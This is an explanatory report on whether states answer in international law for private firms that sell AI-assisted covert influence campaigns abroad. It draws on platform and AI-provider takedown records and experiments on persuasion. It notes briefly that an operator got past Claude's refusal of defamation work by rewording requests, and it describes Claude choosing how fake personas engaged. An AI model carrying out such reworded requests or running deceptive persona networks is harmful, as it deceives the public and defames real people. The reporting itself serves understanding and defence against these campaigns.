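# State responsibility for firms that sell AI-enabled influence operations across borders

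## What is an influence contractor, and which states are involved?

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Many governments and political parties run such operations with their own staff. An influence contractor is a private firm, or sometimes a single freelancer, that runs them for a paying client. The client may be a government, a party, a company or a wealthy individual, and is often in a different country from the contractor. The target audience may be in a third country.

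Few influence contractors advertise under that name. They operate as marketing agencies, political consultancies, lobbyists or pollsters, and some also do a good deal of ordinary work. In 2021 Facebook's analysts began writing about "influence operators for hire". According to The Diplomat's *Facebook Publishes New Influence Operations Report* (2021), they meant media, marketing and public relations firms that target audiences at home and abroad for someone else, and they warned that hiring such firms makes it especially hard to tell who is behind an operation.

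Influence contractors create a legal problem more basic than detection. When a foreign ministry runs fake accounts from its own offices, the state is acting, and the dispute is mostly about proof. If the ministry hires a private company in another country to run the accounts, it is no longer obvious that any state has acted in the legal sense.

### Where public relations ends

Public relations and lobbying are forms of paid persuasion, and both are lawful in most countries. A firm may write a president's speeches, buy advertisements or take officials to meet legislators. Such work becomes an influence operation only if it deceives people about who is speaking, however one-sided the message or unpleasant the client. A foreign firm that publishes a story about a corrupt politician through an invented local newspaper is therefore running an influence operation, even if the story is accurate.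 A nasty, misleading advertisement doesn't count if it carries the client's real name, though it may break other rules.

Facebook made the same distinction when it announced the removal of one contractor's network. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (2019) that the company acted on the accounts' behaviour, "not the content they posted". Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) was Facebook's term for networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. Its *August 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) defined CIB as an organised attempt to sway public debate for strategic ends that relies mainly on fake accounts. If a campaign was domestic and had no government behind it, Facebook removed the accounts and pages directly involved. If a foreign or government actor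 was behind it, Facebook removed everything on the platform that belonged to the operation or to the people and organisations running it. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, keeps the core of that definition in its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*.

Coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is a category in a company's rules. A finding of CIB means that someone broke the platform's terms, but it does not establish that anyone broke the law. CIB is also narrower than "influence operation", because it requires fake accounts. In December 2022, for example, a presenter on the French news channel BFM TV read out an item about sanctions on Russia and the yacht builders of Monaco. An Israeli contractor later showed the clip to undercover reporters as a sample of his work. The presenter and the channel were real, but viewers did not know that a paying client might be behind the item.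 Even on the platforms themselves, the boundary is not always clear. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged "gray areas" between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

A single firm can do both ordinary lobbying or consultancy and covert influence work for the same client. CLS Strategies, a communications firm in Washington, had a publicly disclosed contract to advise Bolivia's interim government on communications for the country's 2020 elections, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *A US PR Firm Steps Into Contested Elections*. But Facebook also traced a network of fake accounts and pages to CLS. The pages posed as independent news outlets, civic groups and political fan clubs, and some praised the interim president and attacked the previous one. Nothing on those pages indicated a link to Washington, so the contract's disclosure did not help Bolivians who came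 across them.

### Who is involved

A single campaign can involve seven parties. In an invented example, Corvia is about to vote on whether to renew a port lease held by its neighbour, Belmark. Belmark's foreign ministry hires Harbour Lane, a twelve-person marketing firm in Arland, to help get the lease renewed. Harbour Lane uses a commercial AI model to write a fake Corvian local newspaper and comments from several hundred fake Corvian readers, then posts both on a social network.

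| Party | In the invented case | Where it can point |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor: runs the campaign | Harbour Lane | To the client, who set the goal and paid |
| Client: pays for it | Belmark's foreign ministry | To the contractor: the ministry bought "communications support" and chose no methods |
| Home state: where the contractor is registered, managed or based | Arland | To Belmark and the firm: no Arland official ordered, funded or knew of the work |
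| Hiring state: a state whose government is the client | Belmark | To Arland: the firm, its staff and its computers are all there |
| Target state: whose public or election the campaign is aimed at | Corvia | To both, but the contract and the bank records are abroad |
| Platform: carries the posts | The social network | To the contractor: it has login records, but no contract |
| AI provider: sells access to the model | The model's developer | To the platform: it has the firm's prompts, but no view of who read the results |

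Arland and Belmark can each give an answer that is true as far as it goes, and Corvia is left with neither. Small changes to the facts make matters worse. If the client is a Belmark shipping company and not the ministry, there is no hiring state at all. If Harbour Lane is registered in Arland but its staff work from somewhere else, there are two home states. (The Montreux Document, an intergovernmental text on private military companies, sorts states into home, contracting and territorial states on much the same logic.)

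The CLS affair produced a real exchange of this kind within days. Bolivia's interim government said it had hired the firm in December 2019 to lobby for international backing and had asked for no other service (Reuters, in Stabroek News, *Bolivia says it hired U.S. lobbying firm*, 2020). CLS said it had a long tradition of promoting free elections and that Facebook had acknowledged a large portion of its activity as legitimate. The US State Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. Evo Morales, the former president whom the pages had attacked, called the affair proof of a "dirty war" against his party. Bolivia was both the hiring state and one of the target states, because the pages tried to influence its own voters. The disclosed contract refers to the 2020 elections and appears to cover more than the lobbying the government described, but nobody has published an instruction from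 the government to create a fake page.

### The trade before generative AI

The British firm SCL (Strategic Communications Laboratories) made this business famous. It was the group behind Cambridge Analytica, which collapsed in 2018 amid a scandal over the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users. The scandal has somewhat obscured what the group had been selling abroad. *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019), the report of an inquiry by the British Parliament's DCMS Committee, listed 28 countries where SCL's companies had taken part in election and referendum campaigns, including Kenya, Nigeria, and Trinidad and Tobago. In the 2010 election in St Kitts and Nevis, their work included a sting in which an operative posing as a property investor offered the opposition leader a bribe.

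SCL was also a contractor to its home state. It trained Ministry of Defence staff in psychological operations and held a security clearance. Brittany Kaiser, a former executive, told the committee that before 2015 SCL's method of audience analysis counted as a weapon, and that the British government had to be told before the firm used it in another country. This is one witness's account, but if it is right, the British government had advance notice of at least some of SCL's foreign work.

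In May 2019 Facebook banned Archimedes Group, a political consulting and lobbying firm in Tel Aviv, and removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events. The network mainly targeted Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia, and its operators posed as locals and local news organisations. About 2.8 million accounts followed its pages. The operators had spent around $812,000 on Facebook advertisements since 2012, in Brazilian reals, Israeli shekels and US dollars.

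Facebook's announcement named the firm but no client, so others tried to infer the client from the posts. Inkyfada's *Who Profits from the Tunisian Facebook Pages Linked to Israel?* (2019) examined the content of nearly all eleven Tunisian pages and found that one political candidate stood out. DFRLab's *Archimedes Ran Politically Charged Facebook Ads in Crisis-Torn Honduras* reported that the operation there supported the government and attacked the opposition. Such inferences are only suggestive, because a government, its party, or a businessman hoping for a favour might have paid for a page that flatters the government.

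In 2020 Facebook removed two more cross-border networks with home states in North America. Facebook's *July 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) tied accounts aimed at six Latin American countries to political consultants and former government employees in Ecuador and to Estraterra, a Canadian public relations firm, which Facebook banned. Facebook (2020) removed the CLS network in August and later corrected its count to 46 Facebook accounts, 41 pages and 24 Instagram accounts, which mainly targeted Venezuela and, to a lesser extent, Mexico and Bolivia. The network spent about $3.6 million on advertising, more than four times the Archimedes figure. Some contractors work only within their own country. In October Facebook removed a network that targeted Ukrainians and was linked to MAS Agency, a Ukrainian firm, and to people associated with a Ukrainian party's campaign (Facebook,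 *October 2020 CIB Report*, 2020).

Between July and December 2022, three reporters saw Team Jorge's sales pitch by posing as agents of an African leader who wanted an election postponed. They attended several online presentations and one meeting at an office in Modi'in, Israel. Andrzejewski (2023), in *Team Jorge*, reported the investigation for the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories and identified "Jorge" as Tal Hanan, an Israeli security entrepreneur. Hanan's software, AIMS, controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles with accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and elsewhere. Given a few keywords about Chad's president, it also generated ten hostile tweets in twelve seconds, some years before the AI-run campaigns of 2025 and 2026. An associate said that one operator could handle 300 profiles. The price for the election job was about 6 million euros.

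Hanan claimed to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successful. Nobody has confirmed this, and he had a commercial reason to exaggerate. When the reporters asked for a demonstration, his accounts spread a false rumour that an internet-famous emu had died. By following the hashtag, the consortium found more accounts in the same network and, through them, about 20 earlier campaigns on almost every continent. It could not identify the client for many of these. One possible explanation, from the intermediary in the BFM TV affair, is that such orders pass through a chain of middlemen "who do not themselves know who the final client is". Hanan denied any wrongdoing.

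*Industrialized Disinformation* (Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard, 2021) found private firms running manipulation campaigns for political actors in 48 countries in 2020, up from 9 in 2017. It counted more than 65 such firms since 2018 and almost $60 million in contracts since 2009. The Oxford team relied largely on press reports, so part of the rise must come from journalists getting better at spotting these campaigns. The spending figure is surely too low because it covers only confirmed contracts. The country count covers where firms operated and gives little indication of where they were based.

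The individual cases are more informative on that last point. The home states in this history are Britain, Israel, the United States and Canada, and Bradshaw and colleagues add Spain, home of Eliminalia, a company that worked on local elections in Colombia. All five hold competitive elections and have functioning courts. This doesn't show that democracies host most of the trade, because reporters and platforms can probably investigate a firm in Tel Aviv or Washington more easily than one in a closed country. But a theory of state responsibility that covered only authoritarian governments would miss all of the best-documented firms.

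### Three meanings of "responsible"

When people say that Britain was responsible for Cambridge Analytica, or Israel for Archimedes, they may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the firm or its managers should answer to the courts and regulators of the home state. SCL did face this kind of liability under national law. In January 2019 it pleaded guilty to ignoring the British data regulator's order to answer an American academic's request for his own data. It was fined £15,000 and ordered to pay £6,000 in costs, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *SCL Elections prosecuted for failing to comply with enforcement notice*. The following year the Insolvency Service barred Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive, from running companies for seven years for letting the firms "market themselves as offering potentially unethical services", Courthouse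 News reported. These services included bribery stings, honey traps and campaigns to discourage people from voting, according to The Next Web's *Honey traps and bribery* (2020). Neither penalty was for running a covert campaign in another country's election.

Responsibility can also mean political accountability, in which ministers owe their own parliament and voters an explanation even if no law was broken. The DCMS Committee asked why a company that ran foreign election campaigns should also win Ministry of Defence contracts. It said the industry's self-regulation was not working and called for a public record of every campaign such firms run, at home or abroad. It also asked the government to study a British version of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which makes people who do political work for foreign clients disclose the relationship, the activities and the money. The committee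 could embarrass ministers but could not force them to act, and its recommendations gave no rights to anyone in St Kitts or Kenya.

The third meaning, which matters most to a target state, is responsibility under international law, where one state must answer to another for a wrong. The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a set of articles that this United Nations body of jurists completed in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A firm's campaign is not attributable to a state merely because the firm is registered there or its owners are citizens. The conduct of private persons, the Commission wrote in its commentary, "is not as such attributable to the State". It reasoned that responsibility should attach to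 what a state does as an organisation, and that people who act on their own account should be treated as doing so.

That leaves the state's own conduct, including what it fails to do. The commentary gives an example from 1923, when gunmen on Greek soil murdered members of an international commission that was marking out the border with Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and to pursue, arrest and try the criminals. Whether states owe each other any comparable care over propaganda is disputed, but the same distinction between private acts and the state's own conduct applies. Corvia has no claim against Arland for what Harbour Lane posted. It may have one for what Arland's officials did, or for what they failed to do when the law required them to act.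 It may also have a claim against Belmark for the ministry's own part in the campaign.

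## What does generative AI change in a contractor's work?

Generative AI mainly reduces the number of people a contractor needs. A paid campaign still involves studying the audience, inventing fake personas, writing the material, spreading it and reporting the results to the client, but a language model can now do a large part of each job. It has helped much less with the trade's oldest difficulty, getting real people's attention.

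Most of the detailed evidence comes from two AI providers, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT). A social media company usually notices a campaign once the posts are out. An AI provider can see plans and drafts because the contractor typed them into its product, but its reports contain little evidence about who read the results. Meta found AI use in every network in its August 2026 report, so using AI no longer distinguishes a campaign from others.

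### The work, stage by stage

A campaign starts with choosing whom to reach and which disputes to inflame. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. BBS fed it census and electoral data, including millions of voter records. The targeting focused on race, religion and royalty, the most sensitive subjects in Malaysian politics. BBS sold access to the whole platform, which it described in its own documents as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

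The boldest claims about profiling come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described GoLaxy's leaked internal documents in a New York Times essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025). According to these documents, GoLaxy's system gathers social media data, builds a psychological profile of each target, writes messages tailored to that profile and delivers them through lifelike fake accounts. The documents are most convincing on data collection, since they include files on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures.

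It is less clear whether GoLaxy used the rest of the system. Goldstein and Benson concluded that it had already done so in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to do so in the United States. GoLaxy denied running bot networks or working on elections. A file on a member of Congress is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't show that a fake account ever approached that person. The product descriptions need the same caution as Tal Hanan's boasts about elections, at least until somebody matches them to actual accounts.

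A fake citizen needs a name, a history and steady opinions, and keeping a hundred of them consistent used to be tedious clerical work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an "influence-as-a-service" operation that ran over 100 personas on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operators used Claude to give each persona a political alignment and keep it consistent across both platforms, write replies in the appropriate language, and draft instructions for image generators.

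AI has changed the writing more than any other part of the work. LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake local news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for readers on six continents. Claude wrote some articles from scratch and adapted others from the work of real journalists. The network sometimes gave one story opposite slants for different audiences, and sometimes added a political angle to a story that had none. The articles carried the bylines of invented reporters. On 11 September 2025 the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, with the tone adjusted for each region. An agency could have hired translators and rewriters to do this before, but few clients would have paid for that much work on sites that hardly anyone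 read.

To spread the articles, LKM paired each site with an account on X and added more than 250 fake commenters. BBS had about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. The 2025 operation was smaller but left more decisions to Claude. When a persona saw someone else's post, Claude decided whether the persona should like, share, comment on or ignore it, according to the client's political aims. Anthropic considered this the most novel part of the case. Team Jorge's operators presumably made those choices themselves.

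Fake accounts also now engage more with real users. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, includes an analysis by Cyabra, a firm that detects fake accounts. Older bots mostly boosted one another, while newer ones use a model to write relevant comments beneath posts by journalists, influencers and public figures, who already have readers. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 and judged 22% of them to be fake.

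Finally, a contractor can use generative AI to build the tools that show clients what they paid for. BBS used Claude to build dashboards that counted the likes and views its fake accounts produced. The count for one senior Malaysian official ran into the millions, though Anthropic could not verify it. The same dashboard let a user set how many artificial views each target should receive. A contractor with such a tool can generate the views itself and then report them as a success, and a client abroad has few ways to check.

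People still make the main decisions. A Kenyan marketer who ordered political tweets from Claude in batches of 50 had already decided on the message, and used the same template to promote retail brands. LKM, too, was a working advertising agency. OpenAI (2025) described an operation that promoted a news brand in Africa and also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling in Russia, which it thought was consistent with a commercial company selling covert influence alongside its other work. One person can be enough to run an operation. In Bangladesh, a single operator used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of a party that had lost power.

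Generative AI makes influence contractors harder for their home state to detect. A government could once have started by looking at firms that employed a lot of writers and account handlers. Now almost any advertising agency has the means to run an influence campaign, and it may do so without hiring more people.

### The missing clients

Anthropic traced both of its 2026 commercial cases to a named company in a named country, but it did not identify the clients.

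The best clue to who LKM was working for is its output on the DRC. Its sites carried 318 articles on the country, which typically favored the Congolese government on mineral deals and on tensions with Rwanda. In the first weeks, most of the fake personas following the network's X accounts had ties to the DRC. Anthropic thought the work might reflect the interests of one or more customers with a stake in the conflict, but it could not confirm who they were and found no evidence that any government had directed the campaign. The 318 articles are less than 4% of the total, and the rest may have been work for other clients or filler to make the sites look like real newspapers.

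The prime minister was the obvious beneficiary of the Malaysian operation, but it is unclear who the client was. Anthropic saw a request for one million artificial views on the prime minister's account, and BBS's dossiers made fabricated allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Bianet's *Turkey-based company linked to Malaysian election influence operation using Claude* (2026) accordingly described the operation as supporting the prime minister. But, as with the Archimedes pages, evidence of who benefited doesn't show who paid. BBS was pursuing a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, and it might have inflated the prime minister's view count for free to demonstrate its services.

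Anthropic established only that the 2025 operation's clients were all outside the United States and had different goals. The operation's narratives resembled those of state campaigns, but Anthropic could not confirm a link to any state.

These gaps follow from what an AI provider can see. A contractor has to tell the model what to write, but not who is paying. From the prompts, the provider can therefore identify the home state fairly well but the hiring state hardly at all, unless the contractor carelessly drafts its proposals or client reports with the same tool. Some contractors do make this mistake. In an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the doctrine file named the people who were to receive the work.

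A ban doesn't necessarily put the contractor out of business either. One contractor that OpenAI banned in 2024 simply changed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked it to an operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year, probably the influence-as-a-service case.

### What a campaign costs

Between September and November 2025, the NATO centre's researchers tested the market for fake popularity by buying engagement for 126 non-political posts. About 30,000 fake accounts supplied roughly 99,000 comments, likes, shares and views on seven platforms. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report a total cost of €252, but they give the same figure for a separate test with advertisements, so the exact price is uncertain, though low. A buyer could get 156,000 fake views on X for €10, and a fake account there cost little more than one euro cent.

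The researchers found that AI material was just as cheap, and that €10 would buy hundreds of generated videos or thousands of images. They also connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to an image generator and a publishing tool. After the initial set-up, the system wrote, illustrated and published posts on every platform in the test without human help.

Platforms have got better at removing fake accounts. Five weeks after the purchases, they had removed an average of 50.4%, up from about 13% in the 2024 round. Removal rates ranged from 96% on the Russian network VKontakte to 4% on TikTok. Fake accounts on X cost only about a cent each, so losing half of them costs a business very little.

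Bought likes come from bots, so they can make a post look popular when nobody has read it. The advertising test comes closer to measuring a real audience because the platforms themselves distributed the posts. The researchers spent €130 on advertisements run from purchased fake accounts and got 206,234 views but only 200 likes, about one for every thousand views. A political advertisement might do better than these deliberately bland ones.

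Team Jorge quoted about 6 million euros for an election. If a client paid that much today, the contractor would need to spend very little of it on writing, translation or fake likes. The client would more plausibly be paying for the contractor's contacts and discretion.

### How far campaigns spread

AI providers rate a campaign's reach on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, proposed in a 2020 Brookings Institution paper of the same name. The scale counts the places a campaign has reached beyond its own accounts, but doesn't measure how many people believed its claims.

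| Category | How far the campaign has got | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan marketer's tweets, rated by Anthropic |
| Two | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | LKM and BBS, rated by Anthropic |
| Three | Several platforms and several communities | The fake news videos in Bangladesh, rated by Anthropic |
| Four | Pick-up by mainstream media | Russian-run radio content in the Central African Republic, rated by Anthropic |
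| Five | Repetition by prominent people | A Russian operation in Latin America, rated by OpenAI |
| Six | A policy response, other concrete action or a call for violence | None of the cases in this section |

Both contractors that Anthropic named are near the bottom of the scale. OpenAI's early cases were similar. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations the company exposed scored above Category Two. Stoic, an Israeli firm, ran one of the five. Nimmo said at the time that AI could raise a campaign's volume and improve its translations but didn't solve the main problem of distribution, the broadcaster KQED reported. Some campaigns still fail completely. In June 2026 OpenAI gave the lowest rating to Chinese posts against American data centres because it saw no sign that they had spread beyond a single platform,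 according to PC Gamer.

Two cases from October 2026 got much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that planted articles about the US-Iran conflict. The Russian operation was the first that OpenAI had rated Category Five, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

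The Russian operators controlled a supposed research centre through an invented persona. The centre employed real people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published seems to have been these employees' own research (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). In May 2026, by their own account, the operators sent Peruvian schools a forged email from an education office in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose name still angers many Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

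AI played a modest part in this operation. The operators drafted some fake leaks and audio scripts with ChatGPT, but they seem to have used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operation also used a forged letter and unwitting employees, which were familiar propaganda methods fifty years ago.

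The Iranian case is closer to contractor work. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's view that it "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", though OpenAI could not identify the actor. The operators polished long articles with ChatGPT and pitched them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets, including one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of them. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but these got very few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same operators used the same model for both, so most of the difference is probably due to the editors who accepted the articles.

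Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranian operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Filling 70 websites that nobody visits is much more impressive as automation, but it achieved less. This suggests that AI makes a contractor most dangerous when it helps convince someone with a real audience that fake material is genuine.

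### Whether they persuade

Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree about how persuasive AI is. In one, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. On this evidence, a contractor with a current model has a better persuader than any person it could hire.

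Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Some of their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade the user.

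The results are consistent if persuasion depends on attention. People in an open debate with a chatbot think about the issue and answer back, but an argument they come across in passing is easy to ignore. Most of what contractors produce is seen in passing, such as a headline in a feed or a stranger's comment under a post. The experiment therefore suggests that this material is less likely to persuade people, though the evidence is indirect because Velez and colleagues tested a chatbot, not a fake newspaper or a network of personas. A persona that draws a voter into a long private exchange might be more persuasive. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, still treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

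### Why low reach does not settle the question of harm

The low ratings describe campaigns at the moment somebody stopped them, and nobody can say how those campaigns would have ended. The ratings therefore don't show that contractors sell a product that doesn't work, or that states needn't worry about them. Anthropic banned LKM's account before the network had built a real audience, but LKM had written its articles to climb search rankings, so readers might have arrived later. The Kenyan marketer was preparing material for an election in 2027.

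Some campaigns don't need a large audience. An election smear, like the one French investigators traced to the Israeli firm BlackCore, only has to reach the voters in that race. The UAE-directed operation drafted testimony for the UN Human Rights Council, where the audience that matters is a few dozen government delegations. The Breakout Scale would rate a rumour that spread across five platforms above a forged document that changed one minister's mind, unless the decision became public and someone connected it to the forgery.

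Even a shift of one percentage point would decide a close election, and a contractor can target the constituencies with the narrowest margins, as BBS's system was designed to do. But there is no direct evidence that BBS or LKM changed any votes, so a target state that claimed they did would be guessing.

The clearest harm is to the people BBS accused in its dossiers of things for which Claude's own searches found no support. This harm doesn't depend on changing votes. If such an accusation persuades one official, an opposition politician can lose a job or a visa, or face a police investigation, and the public may never see the accusation. Claude refused some of the work after identifying one document as political defamation, but the operator reworded the requests and carried on.

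## What do takedown records show about contractors, their clients and their home states?

Most of what the public knows about influence contractors comes from takedown records, the reports that platforms and AI companies publish on networks they have removed or banned. A target state would probably start with these records if it wanted to hold another state responsible. They usually show where the contractor worked and often name the contractor, but they seldom show who paid.

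### How an investigation proceeds

Meta's investigators need a lead to start from, and *Adversarial Threat Report* (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024) describes several. An old inquiry into spam led them to a political network in Bangladesh. In Croatia they started from a report by Gong, a local NGO. After Gong published it, the operators changed the names and profile pictures of their fake accounts, so a public report can also cause investigators to lose evidence.

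Starting from the first few accounts, the investigators look for others that the same people seem to control. They study how the accounts behave, what technical traces they leave and how they connect to one another, because an operator can rewrite a post more easily than hide these things. For example, several accounts may publish identical text within moments. Investigators can link accounts in this way without identifying their owner. The operators of a network aimed at Moldova and Madagascar used anonymising browsers and servers in Lithuania and Transnistria. They made enough mistakes for Meta to link 1,326 Facebook accounts, but Meta still listed the network's origin as unknown.

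Meta then removes the accounts, sometimes bans the firm behind them, and watches for attempts to return. Its published entries follow a fairly fixed form: the number of accounts and pages, their followers, the countries they targeted, their topics and main tactics, and any advertising spending, often with the currencies used. For one Russian network, Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Only a sentence or two covers who was behind the network. That information would matter most to a state bringing a claim, but Meta rarely publishes the evidence for it.

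### What an AI provider can add

An AI provider can catch a campaign earlier than a platform can, when the operators already have email addresses and social media accounts but haven't yet published the finished work. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) calls this an intermediate phase.

Records from AI companies and social media platforms are most useful together. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of websites that it attributed to an Iranian operation. OpenAI looked for related activity on ChatGPT and found the same operators writing posts for X and Instagram. It told other companies, and Meta connected the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign that had targeted Scotland, a link nobody had publicly made before.

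In a similar case in 2026, the International Burke Institute called itself an "expert community" based in Israel, but OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT accounts promoting it came from Russia. Anyone who trusted the institute's description would have blamed the wrong home state. After a tip from OpenAI, Meta found 24 accounts and pages, AI-generated "analysts" who spoke to camera, and research papers by invented authors on real academic sites. The pages had about 200 followers.

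Some of the most revealing prompts ask for help with internal reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and described an effort that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In October 2026, according to NPR, similar reports that Russian operatives wrote for their bosses provided information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

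These documents are better evidence of who gave the orders than fake comments are, but their claims about results are less reliable because employees have reason to exaggerate when reporting to a boss. In the scam cases it published alongside the Chinese one, OpenAI said it could not verify what the operators claimed in their prompts.

### Counting by country

By August 2026, Meta had traced coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) networks to 81 countries and found that they targeted at least 135. Russia was the most common origin, with 53 networks, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14. The United States was the most frequent target, ahead of Ukraine and France.

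These totals group networks by where their operators worked, so they shouldn't be read as counts of state operations. A country's total can include its army, its ruling party and a marketing firm with no link to the government. In *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, an outside compilation of Meta's reports up to the end of 2025, the Russian entries include military intelligence, companies linked to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and media outlets in Crimea. Archimedes, the Israeli firm that Facebook banned in 2019, is in the same "foreign or government" category as Myanmar's armed forces. The compilation is useful as an index, but its totals don't match Meta's. It lists 36 Russian networks and 15 Chinese ones, one more Chinese network than Meta itself counted several months later.

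Outsourcing also makes the country counts harder to interpret. Meta lists one of its 2026 networks under France and Spain, where the freelancers who ran it were based, though it thinks they were working for Russians. The dashboard lists a 2020 network under Russia, even though the network operated through an organisation in Ghana and Nigeria. Both choices are defensible, but a table that mixes them can't reliably show which countries are home states and which are hiring states.

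Meta found that every network in its August 2026 report used AI, though the use ranged from a profile photo to a largely automated production line. Meta had first disclosed an influence operation using the newer generation of AI tools only in May 2024, and the Israeli firm STOIC was behind it, according to NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*. Meta says that its detection methods still work because they rely on behaviour and technical traces, not on spotting AI text. But its evidence comes from the networks it caught, so the report would not include any network that AI had helped avoid detection.

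### Four contractors and their clients

STOIC, a political marketing and business intelligence firm in Tel Aviv, is the best-documented of the four. In May 2024 Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group that Franklin and colleagues linked to the firm. The accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. They commented on the war in Gaza under posts by news organisations and US lawmakers, often when the post was about something else. Real users called the comments propaganda. The campaign also appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Meta banned STOIC and sent it a cease and desist letter.

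OpenAI banned the same firm's ChatGPT accounts, and Nimmo (2024), in *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, described a more varied business. The operators also criticised Qatar's investments in the United States and praised the Histadrut, Israel's trade union federation. In May they began criticising India's ruling party, but OpenAI stopped them within 24 hours. They also seemed to be preparing a campaign for Ghana. Sometimes the same fake persona switched from Canadian to Indian politics within days. This range of work suggests that the firm had more than one client.

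Neither company named a client, but the press did about a week later. Four Israeli officials said that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign aimed at American lawmakers and set aside about $2 million for it, according to a New York Times report, also based on documents, carried in AllSides' *Israel Secretly Targets U.S. Lawmakers With Influence Campaign on Gaza War* (2024). On the same day, the Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter tied five websites to STOIC, Michigan Public (2024) reported. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) notes that the minister, Amichai Chikli, denied the reports. If the officials were right, Israel was both STOIC's home state and its client for the American campaign. The client for the Indian posts is still unknown.

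OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) concludes that a group of banned users were likely on the social media team of a private technology company that worked for provincial governments in China. OpenAI did not name the company or the provinces. The users wrote their prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in which invented Americans complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it helped with other parts of the job, including polishing a work report on Facebook operations. That report recommended believable, everyday personas and spare accounts in case the platform removed the first ones.

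Even if OpenAI is right about the company's customers, a provincial government did not necessarily order the posts about American electricity prices. The company might have produced them for another client, or to show what it could do. OpenAI was more cautious about a second group of accounts in the same report. The prompts from these accounts used many terms from China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

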